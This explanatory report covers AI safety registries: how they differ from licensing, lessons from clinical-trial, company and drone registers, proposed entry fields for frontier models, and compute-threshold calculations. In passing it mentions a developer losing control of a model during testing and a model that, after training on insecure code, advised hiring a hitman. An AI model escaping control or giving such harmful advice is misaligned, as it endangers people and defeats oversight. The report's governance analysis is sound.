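# AI safety registries: what they record, where they exist and how they could govern AI agents

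## What is an AI safety registry?

An AI safety registry is an official or shared record of AI models, systems, developers or agents, kept so that someone can find them, check them and hold a person responsible for them. The term has no settled legal meaning. Governments and scholars also use the terms "algorithm register", "filing system" and "database", and the schemes differ more than these names suggest. China requires companies to register before they offer a chatbot to the public. The United Kingdom requires central government departments to describe their own algorithmic tools in an online list, but departments that fail to do so face no formal consequence. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared the two in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* and found no single model that fits both.

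Scholars' definitions differ in the same way. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, company, piece of property or type of product be "known to a government agency" before it can take part legally in a jurisdiction. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a registry as a central database for collecting, storing and managing information about products, services and the people behind them. The British list is a registry only in the database sense, since nothing stops an unlisted tool from running. Common usage follows this looser sense, so readers can infer very little about a scheme's force from the word "registry" alone.

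The word "safety" describes the purpose of the record, not the models in it, so even a dangerous model can have a complete and accurate entry.

### Basic terms

A model is a trained neural network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is a product that uses one or more models, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under European law, the provider is the company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. An employer that uses the ranking software is a deployer. New York's statute uses the term "developer" instead of "provider".

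A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to measure, so lawmakers often use training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, it covers general-purpose "foundation" models trained with more than 10^26 operations. McKernon and colleagues recommend tracking compute, but they also point out that AI in a high-risk field can do great harm even if it stays under any such threshold.

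An AI agent is an AI system that takes fairly general instructions, makes a plan and carries it out without a person approving each step. It might send an email or sign a contract, for example. The person or company it acts for is its principal. If an agent orders chairs for a dental practice, the practice is the principal and the furniture shop is the counterparty. The shop may have no way to find out who the principal is.

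### Six choices that define a registry

A registry's designers must decide what gets an entry, what event triggers the duty to register, what each entry contains, who keeps the registry, who may read it, and what happens to those who fail to register or give false information.

The registrable unit is the thing that gets one entry in a registry. It can be a developer, a model, a system, a type of agent or a single running copy of an agent. Narrower units mean many more entries, since one developer may have a handful of models, thousands of products may rest on one model, and an agent may run in many copies at once. The unit also limits what an authority can do with the record. For example, an authority can use a list of developers to contact them, but not to suspend one bad model. China has two units because its regulators began with recommendation services and later extended their rules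 to generative models. Its filing for algorithmic services covers effects on users, while its filing for large models covers training data and technical capability.

Registration might be required when training starts, when a model crosses a compute threshold, when it is released to the public or when it is used in a sensitive field. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register before public deployment. New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The difference matters for models that developers use only in-house, because a requirement tied to public release would never apply to them.

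Registry entries range from a name and telephone number to test results. McKernon and colleagues describe the EU's entries for high-risk systems as serving mainly as a contact directory. China asks for a security self-assessment and, for large models, also asks for lists of blocked keywords and sets of test questions. Entries go out of date, so a registry's designer has to specify when registrants must correct them. China gives registrants ten working days after a change. Under the British standard, organisations are asked to update their entries after any "substantive" change, and each decides for itself what is substantive.

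The registrar is the body that keeps the registry. In China, this is the Cyberspace Administration. In New York, it will be a new office in the Department of Financial Services with power under the RAISE Act to write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An early American proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), named the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security as possible homes. The choice depends partly on expertise, because a registrar must understand technical filings to assess them. Pi and colleagues doubt whether even the Chinese authorities can fully verify what companies send them.

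A registry may be open to the public, to the registrar alone, or to buyers who want to confirm one fact. Anyone can search the British list. In China, the regulator sees the full file, while the public gets batches of Word documents that list little more than each product's name, maker, category, purpose and filing number.

Penalties apply both to failing to register and to registering false information. A Chinese company that doesn't file may be unable to launch its service, have to take it down or be fined, and in extreme cases the responsible individuals face criminal liability. McKernon and colleagues propose fines based on a share of annual turnover, and a duty on business users to check that a model is registered. This duty would help enforce registration because unregistered models would lose customers.

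### Four kinds of registry

A model registry lists trained models, usually only the most capable. China's large-model filing is a working example. A system registry lists AI by its use. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for a database in which providers must enter high-risk systems, meaning those used in listed areas such as education, law enforcement and migration. An agent registry ties each agent to a responsible person. Estonia's cabinet approved a bill for one on November 12, 2026 (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). Under the bill, people could register an "agent code", and authorities could then check on whose behalf an agent is acting (Daily Baltic, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*, 2026).

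The remaining kind of registry is a government's list of its own AI, such as the British repository, which had roughly eighty records by 2025. Each entry usually covers a system or tool, as in the EU database. This kind differs from the others because the registrar and the registrants belong to the same government. For that reason, Pi and colleagues warn against judging its lack of penalties by the standard one would apply to private companies.

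One product can fall under several of these registries or under none. For example, an agent that buys chairs may run on a model too small to meet a frontier threshold, and buying chairs is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal controls on agents, says that "probably the majority" of agents fall outside that list.

At software companies, a "model registry" is often a private database that developers use to track versions of trained models, according to a regulatory review also titled *AI Model Registries*. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, includes an "agent register" among the minimum controls such a firm needs, along with a named business owner and a kill switch. Outsiders cannot search these inventories, so they are not safety registries in the public sense.

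Internal inventories begin to matter for public governance when organisations have to report entries to a higher authority. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*, a page that follows the Australian financial regulator's published AI statement, records that the regulator keeps an internal register of AI uses, with an accountable owner for each, and reports high-risk uses to a central agency. Internal inventories also matter wherever a public registry relies on a company's own records. A firm cannot accurately register agents it cannot identify, and *The Integrator Advantage* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell human activity from agent activity.

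### How registration differs from licensing and other duties

A notification duty is the least demanding of the requirements that resemble registration. In its simplest form, it requires a developer to tell an authority once that something has happened or is about to happen. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration repealed in January 2025, went further by requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to keep the government informed of current and planned training and of safety test results. Unlike a notice, which is simply filed, a registry entry has an identifier that others can cite, and someone has to keep it up to date.

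According to McKernon and colleagues, licensing schemes determine who may engage in an activity. They take effect before a product reaches the market and include ways of removing it. Mandatory standards govern how people carry out an activity, and a regulator might enforce them only afterwards. Australia's November 2026 plan would set mandatory standards. McGuirk (2026) reports in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* that every frontier company that wants to operate in the country would have to maintain security controls and manage serious risks or face fines. Australia could enforce these requirements without a registry, but its regulator would need another way to know which companies and models to examine.

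Certification is a statement by a competent body that a product meets a stated standard, so a standard must already exist. An audit examines the evidence at a given date and is often done by an outsider. A registry can hold the results of both, and McKernon and colleagues treat audits and third-party evaluations as additions a government could attach to a registry later.

Incident reporting starts from an event. A New York report of a critical safety incident must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a White House task force told AI companies in October 2026 that they must disclose and remedy security incidents, though the task force's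 statement specified no penalties. Neither duty needs a registry, but an investigator who receives a report will want to know exactly which model it concerns and whom to call.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a fictional company, Northfield, trains a model called Alder with 3 × 10^26 operations, and Northfield's own tests show that Alder gives real help with writing malicious software.

Under a notice duty, Northfield writes to the authority when training passes the threshold and can release its model, Alder, the next day. The authority then knows that Alder exists, but a bank that wants to buy access has no record to look up. If Northfield later retrains Alder, it has to notify the authority again only if the law requires it.

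Under a registration duty, Northfield must file an entry before release that includes the compute figure and the test results, including the malware result. The registrar checks that the form is complete and issues a number. It cannot refuse to register Alder over the malware result. But the bank can check the number, and Northfield must amend the entry after retraining. If the company left out the malware result, an investigator can prove the omission by comparing the entry with the company's test log.

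Under a licensing system, the authority reads the malware result and decides whether Northfield may release Alder. It may refuse or require filters first. Releasing Alder without permission is illegal, even if the model never hurts anyone. The authority must therefore know how much help with malware is too much. McKernon and colleagues recommend leaving licensing out of a first registry because tests and standards for AI are still immature, and a regulator would be enforcing rules whose effects nobody understands well. Someone who thinks the danger is close will find this unsatisfying, since registration alone would let Northfield sell Alder with the malware result on file.

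Real schemes blur these distinctions, and their names are a poor guide. Chinese law distinguishes "registration" (*dengji*), which is mostly record-keeping without prior approval of substance, from "filing" (*beian*), which requires the security self-assessment and ends in an official number. "Filing" sounds milder in English, but it is the stricter procedure, and Pi and colleagues class it as pre-market approval. Hadfield's proposal for frontier models sets no safety standard for entry, but it would let the government suspend a registration when serious risks emerge, and buyers would then have to stop using the model. Whatever its name, a scheme works at least partly as a licence if the registrar can refuse or remove an entry on the merits.

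### Legibility

The case for a registry that does not itself forbid anything rests on an idea Hadfield takes from James Scott, who studied how states came to know their populations. A state can govern only what is visible to it, a quality Scott called legibility. Officials needed maps showing who held each plot so that they could tax land, and they needed fixed surnames to keep track of people. But the official maps also displaced local knowledge and overlapping uses of the same land. A registry has the same weakness, because officials come to focus on what it records.

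Hadfield says AI used to be fairly easy for regulators to understand. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most AI systems did one narrow job, such as telling a malignant tumour from a benign one or predicting who would repay a loan, and were part of products and businesses that regulators already knew. She gives three reasons why general-purpose models made AI harder to understand.

The models have no fixed use, so a regulator who watches only applications never examines the models underneath them. Hadfield compares them to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that run on it. There is also no scientific understanding of why the models behave as they do. A programmer wrote the rules in an aeroplane's autopilot and can trace a failure back to them, whereas training produces a model's rules by trial and error. In one case she cites, researchers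 trained a model further on examples of insecure code, and it began advising people unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. The most advanced models are also built inside private companies, behind trade secrecy, so a regulator cannot rebuild one to study its training the way it could buy a car and take it apart.

Of these three problems, registration helps most directly with secrecy, because it obliges companies to tell the government what they know. It also helps with generality, because it records the model itself, whatever its uses. It does much less about the missing science, since developers can disclose only what they have found out. Hadfield responds that officials with entries from every developer could compare them. If one company reports a dangerous capability, the registrar can ask whether the others have tested for it. China's registry offers some evidence that comparison is useful,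 at least for studying the industry. The public part of each entry contains little information, but Pi and colleagues could still use the whole set to work out how quickly generative AI had spread and which firms dominated the filings. These findings are about the market and don't show how much anyone learns about the models.

Hadfield argues that an AI agent which trades for days on its own needs an entry in a public register, as a company does, because the people it deals with may otherwise be unable to find out whom to sue. Someone suing a company can look up the address it registered for legal papers and serve them there, without having to trace the shareholders.

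## What have registries in other fields achieved?

Advocates of AI registries often point to older registries. Hadfield notes that cars, medical devices, pesticides and public offerings of securities must all be registered in the United States, and McKernon and colleagues add industrial chemicals, radioactive materials and dangerous pathogens. These examples show that governments often use registration, but judging whether it works requires figures on who complied and what changed afterwards. Researchers have produced many such figures for clinical trials, and the British government publishes them for companies. The evidence is much thinner for medical devices, pesticides and drones.

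### Clinical trials

A clinical trial registry has one entry for each trial and is meant to stop two kinds of selective reporting. A research team that measures twenty outcomes and publishes only the one that went well can make a useless drug look effective, so registration makes the team name its main outcome in advance. A company can also leave a failed trial unpublished. To prevent this, a 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on the national registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome.

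The best-known evidence comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). The paper examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found a benefit.

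Registration might have caused the drop by preventing teams from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If those teams had been free to make that choice, almost half of the later trials might have counted as successes.

But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not support a causal conclusion. They could rule out the explanation that later trials compared new drugs with effective older drugs, because the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly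 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Also, 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, the year Congress created the registry, so those teams can only have registered partway through.

Comparing trials from the same period avoids some of these problems. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials registered in advance with trials registered late or never, using 322 trials from 67 medical meta-analyses. The late and unregistered trials tended to show larger benefits. The ratio between the two groups' odds ratios, a standard measure of a treatment's effect, was 0.81, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so chance could explain the gap. *Trial registration as a safeguard against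 outcome reporting bias and spin* covers acupuncture trials and shows no sign of an effect, with significant main results in 52.7% of 110 registered trials and 55.9% of 59 unregistered ones.

These comparisons also have a weakness, because teams that register early differ from those that don't. In Dechartres and colleagues' sample, the median trial registered in advance had 242 participants and the median unregistered trial had 87. Together, the studies suggest that registration may reduce selective reporting somewhat, but it is unlikely to have caused the fall from 57% to 8% alone.

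The evidence on what makes people register is clearer. In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made registration before enrolment a condition of publication for trials starting that July or later. Among the trials that Dechartres and colleagues studied, 5 of the 162 that started earlier were registered in advance (3%), compared with 69 of the 133 that started later (52%). Researchers wanted to publish, and the editors could refuse trials that were not registered. But 22 of the later trials were published without ever being registered, so either the editors did not always enforce the rule or some journals did not follow it.

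The duty to post trial results had no such gatekeeper. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors posted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The US government had the worst record, posting results on time for 31.4% of its trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have raised over $4 billion, but they found no record of any fine.

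FDA warnings seem to prompt sponsors to post overdue trial results. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, obtained the 57 preliminary notices about missing results that the agency had sent between 2013 and April 2021. More than 90% of the recipients had posted their results by August 2021, and those who responded took a median of about three weeks. The FDA chose whom to warn and there was no comparison group, so some recipients might have posted anyway. Still, such a quick response from sponsors who were already overdue is unlikely to be a coincidence.

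Yet the FDA has warned few sponsors. It sent 232 preliminary notices and 8 formal ones in the thirteen years to April 2026, according to Wicks and Clissold (2026) in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. It had imposed no fines by November 2026, according to the campaign group TranspariMED in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. In March 2026 the agency emailed reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. An internal FDA analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers.

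An independent tracker puts the share of missing results at 21.5%, so the size of the problem is in dispute. TranspariMED blames part of the problem on the wording of the law, because officials must search a trial's file to find out whether the duty applies to it. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. In some cases the original sponsor no longer exists.

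Even a poorly enforced registry lets outsiders count missing registrations and results. DeVito and colleagues built a public website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that, of 1,091 trials at seven universities, 64% were registered in advance and 46% had summary results in a registry. Without registries, nobody outside a company or university would know that many of its unpublished trials had taken place.

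### Companies and their owners

The British company register lists each company's address, its directors and the people who control it. Companies must file this information and confirm it every year. Until recently, the registrar, Companies House, did little to check it, and directors and owners could avoid confirming who they were. Wrong entries could stay up for long periods, and removing one often took an outside complaint or a lengthy legal process, according to Companies House's *Then and now* (2025).

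A 2023 statute gave the registrar at Companies House powers to question, reject and remove information. In the first year of using them, from March 2024, staff removed false or misleading information affecting 100,400 companies and rejected more than 10,200 suspicious applications. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) describes three connected firms that had helped to register more than 11,000 companies, mostly for clients in China. Many of these companies shared a single address, where post accumulated. Five other companies with no genuine business had filed false accounts showing turnovers of up to £642 million.

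These figures measure how much the registrar has removed, not how accurate the register now is. The first year's removals affected a little under 2% of the roughly 5.5 million companies on the register, and nobody knows how many false entries remain.

Since November 18, 2025, a new company's directors have had to prove their identity before it can be set up, and existing directors had to do the same over the following year. By November 2026, about 90% of live companies had complied, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The identity checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, which is the most direct evidence that the register became more accurate.

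Companies House sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance between November 2025 and May 2026, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement*, and 183,000 controlling shareholders had still not complied that May. The first prosecutions by the Insolvency Service, which enforces company law, ended in September 2026 with fines of between £80 and £307. One of the three directors prosecuted had verified her identity about nine months late, shortly before her court date, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026).

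Fines that small may prompt a forgetful director to comply, but they won't deter a money launderer. Identity checks also don't reveal who really controls a company. Companies House lists "front directors" among the common abuses of its register, and a person who lends their name to someone else's company can pass the check with a genuine passport.

A separate British register covers foreign companies and other overseas entities that own land in the country. Since 2022 they have had to declare their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. Those that don't register cannot easily sell, lease or borrow against their property. Companies House reports that some 33,100 had registered by March 2026. It had also issued 445 penalties, worth £23 million, for failure to register, and later reversed, waived or wrote off 144 of them.

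The restriction on property has an advantage over the fines because it applies as soon as an owner tries to sell or borrow against the property, even if officials have never been able to reach them. But it puts less pressure on an owner who is content to hold a London house for thirty years.

### Medical devices, pesticides and dangerous materials

American makers of medical devices register their premises and list each device they sell. Another database records devices' unique identifiers, names, models and versions, so that officials can follow a product through its life. Hospitals, patients and manufacturers report injuries and malfunctions to a separate system. McKernon and colleagues say these records support approval before sale and monitoring afterwards. If a pump fails, for example, a hospital can use the identifier to check whether its own pumps are the same version.

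Listing a device with the FDA does not mean the agency has approved it. For pesticides, by contrast, registration is the permission to sell. The Environmental Protection Agency examines the manufacturer's data on a product and can refuse to register it or later cancel its registration.

Europe's chemicals law falls between these two. Companies that make or import more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply toxicity data, which the authorities evaluate. The most worrying substances need special authorisation. American laboratories that handle listed pathogens face even closer scrutiny. Inspectors confirm what the laboratories have disclosed, and key staff undergo background checks.

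The registry's contribution is hard to measure in any of these fields because it operates alongside testing, approval and inspection. A successful recall, for example, may be due to the identifier database or to the inspectors. These examples therefore support the claim that a regulator with strong powers benefits from good records. They lend much less support to the AI registry that McKernon and colleagues propose, which would have neither licensing nor mandatory standards.

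### Drones

Drones are the closest precedent for registering something cheap that people own in large numbers. In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration began requiring the owners of small drones to register before flying them outdoors. Hobbyists register once, as owners, and mark all their drones with the same number. Owners who fail to register risk civil and criminal penalties.

John Taylor, a hobbyist, challenged the rule. In May 2017, in *Taylor v. Huerta*, a federal appeals court in Washington struck it down for model aircraft because a 2012 statute had barred the agency from making new rules about them. Congress restored the registration requirement that December. The case was about the agency's authority, so it did not settle whether registration made flying safer.

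The compliance rate is also uncertain. The agency knows how many people have registered, but it has no complete list of drone owners, and a shop can sell a drone without checking that the buyer has registered. A number on the body of a drone is of little use to someone watching it fly overhead. The agency later required most registered drones to broadcast an identifier in flight, which addressed that problem but did nothing to get unregistered owners to register.

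### When registries work

Compliance was highest where registrants needed something from someone who would check that they had registered. Researchers need a journal to publish their work, founders need a certificate of incorporation, and landowners who want to sell need a buyer. Compliance was lower among drone owners and among trial sponsors with disappointing results to post, who had no such need.

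Such a check gets people to register, but it does not ensure that their entries are accurate. Someone has to compare the entries with the facts, as Companies House began to do in 2024. Penalties matter mainly when registrants expect the authority to use them. Most sponsors missed the deadline even though the FDA could impose very large fines, but they usually complied after receiving a letter about a particular trial. An authority can send such letters only if it can tell who is covered, so enforcement requires a clear definition of the registrable unit.

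These lessons rest on a few cases, and registries tend to introduce the useful features together. Britain introduced powers of removal, identity checks and new penalties within about two years, so it is impossible to tell from the improvement which of them helped most. Better detection can also make a register look worse for a while, because staff find existing false entries.

### Where AI differs

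A registrar can prevent a company from existing by refusing to register it, because a company comes into existence when it is registered. An AI model works without being registered, so registration can affect it only through the people who develop, sell, host or use it.

Models are also easy to copy. A manufacturer can recall a faulty pump, but once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone may hold a copy. Suspending the model's registration has no effect on those copies unless their users stop running them. Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's registration every time it calls the model over the internet. That could work for models on a developer's own servers. She leaves open whether the duty to check should also apply when a business downloads a model and uses it only internally.

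Further training can also make a model's entry out of date. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. To limit paperwork, developers could group models into families and keep full information only on the most capable ones. But a weaker model with poorer safeguards might then have no up-to-date entry.

Enforcing a registry against developers abroad is another problem. Britain has leverage over foreign landowners because their land cannot leave the country. Even so, Companies House has had to check addresses against foreign registries and send penalty notices by tracked international post. A foreign AI company may have no property or staff in the places where people use its model.

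Requiring business buyers to check registration would help here, as Hadfield argues, because foreign developers would have to register to sell to them. This resembles the journal editors' rule and would probably work best with large companies that have compliance departments. It would not stop criminals or private individuals who download a model at home.

A registry of frontier models would have an easier task than the FDA in one respect. Few companies can afford to train such models, so a small expert staff could read every entry and question the developers about it. Registering AI agents would be more like registering drones, since agents are cheap and numerous.

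## What would a registry of frontier models record?

Two proposals describe what developers would have to enter in a registry of frontier models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called for a short confidential disclosure, and Hadfield restated the plan in 2026. McKernon and colleagues published a much longer design in 2024, with margins of error for some fields. Hadfield is an author of both proposals, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the longer one, so agreement between the two shouldn't count as independent support.

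### A short disclosure to the government

The 2023 proposal puts the threshold slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, which the research group Epoch AI estimates was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Hadfield explains that she and her co-authors chose this threshold because governments knew almost nothing about what lay beyond it, and that they expected it to move. They did not think danger began at that point, so a model's entry in the registry would not indicate whether it is dangerous.

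Under the 2026 version, a developer would disclose how much compute and data it used in training and how many parameters, or weights, the model has. It would describe the nature and sources of the data, the tests it had run on the model's behaviour and safety, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The 2023 version also covers training methods. Developers would keep the model and the training files.

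Companies would not have to run any particular test, so comparing entries would reveal a gap in one company's testing only if a rival had run the missing test.

Only the government would see the disclosures. Hadfield compares them to tax records, which give officials commercial details without making them public. The draft EU AI Act of 2023, by contrast, would have required developers to register details of their foundation models in a public database. Under the American proposal, a developer that filed an inadequate or deceptive disclosure would face penalties, at minimum removal from the registry.

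### The fields of an entry

McKernon and colleagues want the registry to collect mostly information that developers already have. They recommend eleven groups of fields.

| Field | What the developer would enter | Margin or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal name, registration number, legal form, address and emergency contact; name, market status and release date of each model version | Ownership, insurance and major clients are optional extras |
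| Openness | Licence, and whether users can get the weights, training data and source code | Also covers parts of a model |
| Size | Total parameters, and the average number active in use | Total within 10% |
| Compute | Operations used in initial training, retraining and fine-tuning | Within 10% of an independent assessment |
| Training data | Number of tokens (word fragments or similar units), and types of data chosen from a list | Tokens within 5%; no sources or copyright status |
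| Architecture | General type, number and types of layers, any external memory, kinds of input and output | Too little detail for a rival to copy the design |
| Hardware | Total speed of the computing clusters; own premises or a named cloud provider | No locations; chip numbers and models recommended less strongly |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, training data, source code and personal data | Description only at first |
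| Tests | Methods and results of the developer's own tests, including successful attempts to get past safeguards | No compulsory tests |
| Functions | A few plain sentences on the model's purpose, its main alternative uses, and links to documentation | Not every possible use |
| Monitoring after release | Warning signs the developer watches for, the level that triggers a response, and when it would tell the government | No direct monitoring by the government |

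Hadfield wants a registry to record the sources of training data. McKernon and colleagues leave them out of their proposal because companies treat their data collections as a competitive advantage and could face copyright lawsuits if they listed the sources. They expect a dispute over sources to delay the whole registry. Without this information, an official would know that a model was trained on 40 trillion tokens of text but not whether the text included a collection of virology papers.

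The openness field matters because "open" has several meanings. In this scheme, a model is open-weights if anyone can obtain the weights but not the source code, and open-source if anyone can obtain both. An official who learns of a dangerous flaw needs to know at once whether the developer can still withdraw the model.

The tests field is probably the most useful for safety, but also the least consistent. One developer might report hundreds of results and another three, using different methods. McKernon and colleagues favor eventually requiring standard tests, but in 2024 they judged that existing tests could not show that a model was safe.

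### When developers would register and update

McKernon and colleagues chose to have developers register models just before public release because a developer that registers early in training cannot yet report test results or the compute it will use for fine-tuning, and because many models are never released. They accept that a model can cause harm earlier, for example if someone steals its weights or its developer loses control of it during testing. In the long term, they want governments to track models throughout development, much as the FDA requires registration of a new drug before clinical trials begin.

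Between the twice-yearly checks, a developer would file a full new entry only for a model that exceeds the previous best in its family by about 20% or more in parameters, total compute, training data or a specific dangerous ability. If the family's largest model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, a successor that took 1.4 × 10^26 would need only a name in the registry, while one that took 1.5 × 10^26 would need a full entry.

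Companies would have an incentive to put all their models in one family. To discourage this, every member of a family would need the same security measures and openness, and any later legal duty on one member would apply to all. A model released more than two years after the family's registration would start a new family, because better training methods can make a model far more capable at the same size.

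The 20% rule works well for models that improve by growing, but badly for a version that reasons much better after a modest amount of extra training. McKernon and colleagues therefore include dangerous abilities in the rule, but they admit that reliable tests of those abilities did not yet exist.

### The buyer's duty and the off-switch

The 2023 proposal would make it unlawful for any company, government or individual to use an unregistered model above the threshold. Hadfield's 2026 version would require only commercial buyers to check that a model is registered. McKernon and colleagues also expect the duty to work mainly between businesses, since prosecuting members of the public for using a chatbot would waste public money.

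The registrar would give each model a unique identifier and run a public search page so that people could easily check whether a model was registered. The rest of the entry would stay confidential. Developers could also display a certificate or symbol. McKernon and colleagues suggest that the buyers' duty could begin six to twelve months after the registry opens, with fines that rise with the scale of use.

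A buyer who finds no entry for a model cannot tell whether it is illegally unregistered or falls below the compute threshold, because customers cannot measure how much compute went into it. McKernon and colleagues expect sellers to guarantee in their contracts either that the model is registered or that it doesn't need to be. That would suit a bank with lawyers, but a small shop would probably accept the seller's standard terms, whatever they said.

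Hadfield's off-switch depends on the same check. Suppose a bank uses Alder, a model from the fictional company Northfield, and a rival developer reports that its own similar model can help design a pathogen. The registrar asks Northfield to test Alder for this ability, Northfield finds that Alder has it, and the registrar suspends Alder's registration. The bank's software checks Alder's status before each request, so it stops using the model. Other business customers' software does the same, and Alder loses most of its market within hours without anyone entering Northfield's data centre.

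Suspending a model so quickly could also do damage. A hospital that had built its appointment system on Alder would lose that system through no fault of its own. Hadfield would allow suspension for "significant enough risks", so a legislature would still have to decide who judges the evidence, how a developer can appeal and whether essential services get time to switch. Engineers would have to decide whether customers' software should stop using every registered model if the registry's own server failed, or carry on without checking. Carrying on would be safer for the hospital, but an attacker could then defeat a suspension by knocking the registry offline.

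### Calculating training compute

Most thresholds use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For a large language model, the approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly twice as many operations. The total is six for each parameter and each token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula as one way to make the estimate.

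Consider two fictional models, Birch and Hazel. Birch has 5 × 10^11 parameters and trains on 4 × 10^13 tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

Hazel has 3 × 10^10 parameters and trains on 2 × 10^13 tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24

Birch used twelve times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations and 20% more than the threshold of 10^26 in New York's RAISE Act. Hazel used 36% of the EU threshold and less than 4% of New York's.

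McKernon and colleagues would require registration for a model that met any of four conditions: 10^26 operations, 10^14 training tokens, 10^12 active parameters, or 10^23 operations combined with a link to a high-risk field. The high-risk fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy or improve itself. A model has such a link if its training data came mainly from the field or if someone has shown that it makes dangerous work there easier. Birch would have to register because of its compute alone, but Hazel only if it had such a link.

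This last condition could cover far more models than its drafters intended. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations. If ordinary small models become good at hacking, hundreds could qualify.

The permitted margin of error matters near a threshold. The European Commission lets providers be wrong by up to 30% of their reported estimate, so if the report for Birch is 1.2 × 10^26, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold. With the 10% margin that McKernon and colleagues recommend, the whole range would be above the threshold.

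A registrar can also use the formula to check an entry. If Birch's developer reported the parameters and tokens correctly but gave its compute as 6 × 10^25, that figure would not match the formula's result. The registrar can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Training Birch on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would take about 94 days.

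The formula applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For sparse models, which use only some of them, N has to be the number used per token. If Birch used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold and far below the American one.

Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, although its scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61 to 528. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance also falls over time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that it halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about two and a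 half years later.

### What training compute leaves out

Training compute is a reasonable proxy for the ability of conventional language models. Epoch AI could estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. But it did not try this for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because they also use a lot of computation when answering questions.

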